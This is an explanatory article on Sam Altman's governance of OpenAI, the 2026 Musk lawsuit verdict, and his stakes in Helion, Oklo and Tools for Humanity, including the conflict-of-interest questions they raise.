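In October 2025, after 18 months of negotiation involving two state attorneys general, OpenAI replaced the capped-profit company with a public benefit corporation. This is a for-profit company that must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside its owners' returns. The change removed the caps on investors' returns. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, still oversees the company and received 26% of it, while Microsoft held 27%.

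Musk had sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of betraying OpenAI's charitable purpose and enriching themselves. His lawyers argued that the nonprofit had become a shell after staff and intellectual property moved to the for-profit company in 2019. OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk's donations, which he put at $38 million, came without conditions. They also said he had supported a for-profit arm himself and was now trying to damage a competitor of xAI, the AI company he founded in 2023.

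In his lawsuit, Musk wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and to dismantle the for-profit company, and OpenAI and Microsoft risked having to pay up to $150 billion to the nonprofit, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). After a three-week trial in Oakland, the nine jurors took less than two hours on May 18, 2026, to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed his claims.

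The time limit was three years, and the jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its nonprofit origins (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Altman therefore kept his post without a ruling that he had acted properly. Musk's lawyer said he would appeal.

The trial also showed how much OpenAI had grown. Its valuation of $852 billion was more than ten times the figure before Altman's dismissal, and Brockman's stake was worth about $30 billion, according to the Associated Press' *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The company was then preparing to list its shares on the stock market but has since delayed the listing.

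### Altman on the pace of AI

On September 12, 2026, Altman publicly backed Amodei's call to slow the development of advanced AI and proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies. In 2015 he had argued that nobody could stop AI, so someone other than Google should develop it first, which was a reason to hurry. He could still believe AI is unstoppable and support a slowdown, but it would require OpenAI and its rivals to hold back in a race he once thought worth joining. He had favored a check on AI developers from the start, when he wanted OpenAI's board to approve any release that might endanger humanity.

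## What were his roles at Helion, Oklo and Tools for Humanity?

While running OpenAI, Altman has held senior posts at three companies that could benefit from the spread of AI. Helion and Oklo want to sell electricity from new kinds of nuclear plant, and AI data centers need a great deal of power. Tools for Humanity offers people a way to show online that they are human, as convincing AI-generated text and video make it harder to tell people from machines. *Sam Altman is plowing ahead with nuclear fusion* (Mollman, 2023) described his ventures as linked in some ways.

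### Helion

Nuclear fusion releases energy by joining light atoms, as the sun does. Most fusion companies plan to use the heat to drive a steam turbine, but Helion wants to generate electricity directly. Its machine uses magnets to squeeze a very hot gas of deuterium and helium-3. When the gas expands, it pushes against the magnetic field, which drives a current through the surrounding coils. Helion argues that this is more efficient and needs fewer moving parts, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is in talks to buy fusion energy from Helion* (2026). No company has yet shown that a fusion machine can produce more electricity than it consumes.

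Altman became Helion's chairman in 2015. In 2021 he personally put $375 million into its $500 million funding round. In May 2026 he testified at the Musk trial that he owned roughly a third of the company, GeekWire reported.

Altman left Helion's board on March 23, 2026, according to *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman exits Helion Energy's board as firms explore partnership* (Lamba, 2026). He said he could no longer serve on the boards of both Helion and OpenAI because the companies were starting to explore working together "at significant scale". He kept his Helion shares and said he would stay out of the negotiations.

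Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gave the proposed terms the same day, from one unnamed person. OpenAI would initially get 12.5% of Helion's output, with a target of 5 gigawatts by 2030 and 50 gigawatts by 2035. The calculation for 2030 is:

1. If 5 gigawatts is 12.5% of the output, the total is 5 ÷ 0.125 = 40 gigawatts, about as much as 40 large conventional reactors produce.
2. Helion expects each plant to produce 50 megawatts, or 0.05 gigawatts.
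3. It would therefore need 40 ÷ 0.05 = 800 plants by 2030.

Helion would need another 7,200 plants by 2035 if OpenAI's share stayed the same, a figure BusinessGhana also calculated in *Helion in talks with OpenAi*. The Next Web's lower figure of roughly 100 plants by 2030 covers only the electricity going to OpenAI. Both figures are very high for a company that is still building its first plant, Orion, in Malaga, Washington.

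OpenAI and Helion have signed at least one agreement about electricity, but apparently not a firm order. Altman testified that a 2024 agreement gave OpenAI the opportunity to buy power later, and that he knew of a second agreement in March 2026 but not its details. OpenAI had not bought any power from Helion by then. Shopifreaks' *A WSJ report finds Sam Altman sought OpenAI investment in companies* (2026), which summarizes the Wall Street Journal's reporting, describes a right to buy up to 50 gigawatts by 2035. A right to buy costs OpenAI little if Helion fails, but it can help Helion raise money.

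In June 2026 Helion raised $465 million at a valuation of $15.5 billion, nearly three times its value in January 2025 (Mathur, 2026, *Nuclear startup Helion hits $15.5 billion valuation in latest funding round*). It added $35 million to the round in September (Stiffler, 2026, *Helion funding round grows to $500M amid uncertainty*). The next month it lined up a possible $175 million federal award to develop chips that can handle its machines' electrical pulses (Stiffler, 2026, *Fusion startup Helion lines up potential $175M CHIPS award*).

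Helion's timetable has become vaguer, however. In 2023, the company agreed to supply Microsoft with 50 megawatts from 2028. Neuhauser (2026), in *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy*, found that Helion now promised only "initial operations" that year on its website. A Helion executive had said over the summer that the plant would not reach full power in 2028. The company had also stopped promising that its Polaris prototype would produce "net electricity", meaning more than the machine consumes. It once expected that result as soon as 2024, but now aims to show that some fusion energy can become electricity, a much easier test.

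Two physicists published papers in 2026 that question Helion's method. Timothée Nicolas concluded that a machine like Polaris probably could not produce enough fusion energy to overcome its losses. Helion's design assumes that the fuel's ions stay much hotter than its electrons, but Karl Lackner found that they probably would not in a power plant. Helion replied that it can recover electricity far more efficiently than older estimates suggest, and can do so before the ions cool. Polaris reached 150 million degrees Celsius in February 2026, which is progress, but temperature alone doesn't show whether the machine can overcome its losses.

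### Oklo and AltC

Oklo uses fission, the splitting of heavy atoms, as existing nuclear plants do. Its planned reactor, Aurora, would produce about 75 to 100 megawatts, a tenth or less of a large plant's output. Aurora is a fast reactor, meaning it does not slow down the neutrons that split the atoms. Such reactors can extract more energy from uranium and use some of the longest-lived waste as fuel. Oklo plans to own its plants and sell the electricity under long-term contracts.

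Altman invested early and became chairman in 2015. Nine years later he took Oklo public through AltC, a special purpose acquisition company, or SPAC. A SPAC raises money on the stock market first and looks for a business afterward. In this case:

1. In July 2021 AltC sold shares at $10 each and put the $500 million it raised into a trust. Altman was its chief executive and ran it with the investment banker Michael Klein's firm, Churchill Capital.
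2. In July 2023 AltC agreed to merge with Oklo, valuing it at $850 million before the new money.
3. AltC's shareholders could take their cash back instead of staying for the merger. Many did, but about $306 million was left for Oklo.
4. In May 2024 the merger closed. Oklo's owners exchanged their shares for AltC shares, and AltC took Oklo's name and kept its place on the New York Stock Exchange.

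Altman was both chairman of Oklo and chief executive of AltC, the SPAC buying it. A SPAC's organizers also have a reason to complete a merger even at a poor price, because the shares they got cheaply become valuable only if a merger goes through. AltC had to disclose these interests before its shareholders voted. Oklo's shares fell by more than half on their first day of trading.

Altman stepped down as Oklo's chairman in April 2025, and its chief executive, Jacob DeWitte, replaced him. Dalton (2025) explained in *Sam Altman Steps Down As Chair Of Nuclear Startup Oklo* that Altman wanted to avoid a conflict of interest before Oklo and OpenAI discussed a supply agreement. Oklo's shares fell 12% in after-hours trading, according to NBC Miami's *Sam Altman steps down as Oklo board chair* (2025).

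At that point Oklo had an agreement to provide the data-center company Switch with up to 12 gigawatts, which would take at least 120 Aurora reactors. But it had no license to build one. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had rejected its first application in 2022 because key information was missing, and Oklo was preparing a second. In January 2026 Meta, not OpenAI, agreed to back a 1.2-gigawatt group of Oklo reactors in Ohio. Oklo aims to start its first plant, at Idaho National Laboratory, before 2030.

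### Tools for Humanity

Altman founded Tools for Humanity in 2019 with Alex Blania, a physicist who is its chief executive, and Max Novendstern, who later left. Altman is its chairman. Venture capital firms, including Andreessen Horowitz and Blockchain Capital, have supplied much of its funding. The company launched its network as Worldcoin in July 2023 and renamed it World in October 2024.

The network's service, known as proof of personhood, has three parts:

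- **The Orb** is a metal sphere with cameras that photographs a person's eyes. It checks that a living person is present and turns the pattern of each iris into a numerical code. The network then compares the code with those of everyone already enrolled.
- **World ID** is the digital identity that a person receives if the code is new. A cryptographic key on the person's phone can prove to a website that its holder is enrolled without revealing which person it is. The website can also recognize a second account from the same person.
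- **The Worldcoin token** is a cryptocurrency that the network gives to people who enroll, where local law allows it. It rewards them for joining, and Altman has suggested that such a network could one day distribute some of the wealth AI creates.

The company chose irises because the system must compare each newcomer with everyone already enrolled. Suppose one comparison in a billion wrongly finds a match. With a billion people enrolled, a newcomer would have about a 63% chance of at least one false match. At an error rate of one in a trillion, the chance would be about 0.1%. Tools for Humanity argues that faces and fingerprints are not distinctive enough at that scale.

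But even a perfect scan shows only that a unique person enrolled at some point. That person could sell the identity or let a program use it.

Regulators objected mainly to how the company collected eye scans and what it kept. Kenya suspended enrollment in August 2023, and in May 2025 its High Court ordered the company to delete Kenyans' data. Spain and Portugal imposed temporary bans in March 2024, after complaints that it had scanned minors and that people couldn't withdraw their consent. In January 2025, Brazil barred it from paying for scans, because an offer of money can pressure poor people into consenting.

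The company replied that the Orb deletes its photographs after sending an encrypted copy to the user's phone, and that only adults may enroll. The company also splits the iris codes into encrypted fragments and stores them with separate organizations. It considers the fragments anonymous, which would put them outside European privacy law. In December 2024 Bavaria's data protection authority, which leads the case in the European Union, ordered the company to offer deletion that complied with that law, and the company appealed.

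This dispute stems from the network's basic design, which requires keeping something derived from a person's eyes because otherwise that person could delete the record and enroll again. Better encryption makes a leak less likely, but it doesn't give people the right to have every trace erased.

Worldcoin offered some scans in the United States in 2023, although older accounts often say it never operated there. It withheld the token from people in the country because the legal status of cryptocurrencies was uncertain. It opened fully in six American cities, including San Francisco and Los Angeles, on May 1, 2025. By December 2025 it had scanned fewer than 20 million people worldwide, less than 2% of its goal of one billion.

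### Altman's pay and investments

Altman receives little money directly from OpenAI. He told a Senate committee in May 2023 that OpenAI paid him enough for health insurance and that he had no equity. His 2024 salary was $66,000, according to Wallstreetcn's *As OpenAI Plans IPO, Altman Reported to Push Company Investment* (2026). OpenAI's 2025 restructuring gave him no shares, though he has a small indirect stake through Y Combinator.

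His wealth comes from other companies, and some of them do business with OpenAI. A document shown at the Musk trial listed nine such companies in which he had invested. Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026) reported that the holdings were worth more than $2 billion at the end of 2025. The five companies below show how much they varied:

| Company | Altman's stake, end of 2025 | Business with OpenAI |
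|---|---|---|
| Helion (fusion) | $1.7 billion | Possible future electricity supply |
| Stripe (payments) | $633 million | Payments in ChatGPT |
| Retro Biosciences (anti-aging drugs) | $258 million | Research partnership |
| Cerebras (chips) | $3.2 million | $10 billion computing deal |
| Reddit (discussion site) | None; worth over $600 million in March 2024 | $200 million data deal |

The size of a contract is a poor guide to how much Altman could gain from it. The Cerebras deal is very large, but his stake in the company was very small compared with his fortune. Helion made up about two thirds of the value in the table. Neither Oklo nor Tools for Humanity was among the nine companies.

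Forbes put his net worth at $4 billion in May 2026, but Helion's $15.5 billion valuation in June probably made that figure out of date. 新智元's *奥特曼私人提款机曝光，OpenAI埋6650亿暗雷* (2026), a hostile Chinese article that draws on the Wall Street Journal, then valued his Helion stake alone at $4.1 billion or more. That estimate is plausible, since a one-third stake would be worth about $5.2 billion before dilution by new investors. However, Helion has no revenue, and Altman could not easily sell his shares.

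### What recusal leaves in place

Altman testified that he was "recused from it on both sides" when OpenAI and Helion made their 2024 agreement, and that he did not sign it. He said the recusal covered the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms.

Recusal from approving a deal does not cover how the deal begins. Altman also testified that he had asked OpenAI's board in late 2022 to explore working with Helion, and had vouched for it as a good deal. In the Reddit deal, he took part in the negotiations. He called this a standard recusal because other people were in the room and the board would approve the terms. He said the deal grew out of mediation under threat of legal action, and that the board wanted him there because he knew the most about it. That may have been sensible, but a negotiator influences the terms that reach the board for approval.

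The most serious allegation is about a deal that OpenAI turned down. According to Wall Street Journal reporting summarized by Business Today (2026), Altman proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion, which was behind schedule and short of cash. The deal would have valued Helion at about $35 billion, compared with $5.4 billion in January 2025, and Altman's own stake at roughly $10 billion. Investors who bought shares in June paid less than half the proposed price. The proposal shows why OpenAI needed safeguards, and its refusal suggests that they worked on that occasion.

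Leaving Helion's board freed Altman from a director's legal duty to act in the company's interest, which he could not fully do while also serving a buyer of its electricity. He said his departure would make governance easier for both companies but acknowledged that he would still have a financial interest (Business Today, 2026).

His shares still give him a financial incentive. If they are worth $4.1 billion, a 1% rise in Helion's value would add $41 million to his stake, more than 600 years of his OpenAI salary. He testified that he spends "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI securing energy and computing power, so he can influence how much electricity OpenAI seeks, and from what kinds of supplier, without joining a negotiation with Helion.

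His colleagues also know what he owns. In a letter to Altman on May 8, 2026, the House Oversight Committee (2026) cited reports that the proposed investment had unnerved some employees, who avoided an internal chat channel about it because they feared their comments might end up in court. The committee also noted that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, owned part of Altman's family fund. Brockman has invested in Helion too, so Altman's recusal alone does not remove everyone with a stake from the decision. The committee relied on press reports and was asking for documents, so its letter is not independent evidence of wrongdoing.

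Bret Taylor, OpenAI's chairman, has defended Altman as transparent about his investments. The Next Web links the remark to Helion's deal with Microsoft in May 2023, but Taylor joined the board only that November, so he must have made it later. Transparency lets directors spot a conflict and keep Altman out of a vote. That is an improvement if the previous board knew as little about his investments as the Journal reported. But it does not change what he stands to gain, and outsiders have had little chance to judge how well the arrangement works. The committee noted that OpenAI had not disclosed details of the audit committee it set up to review such conflicts.

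In May 2026, ten Republican state attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to examine the matter before OpenAI lists its shares. The commission declined to comment. A listing would force some disclosure in any case, because American rules require listed companies to report transactions above $120,000 in which an executive has a material interest.
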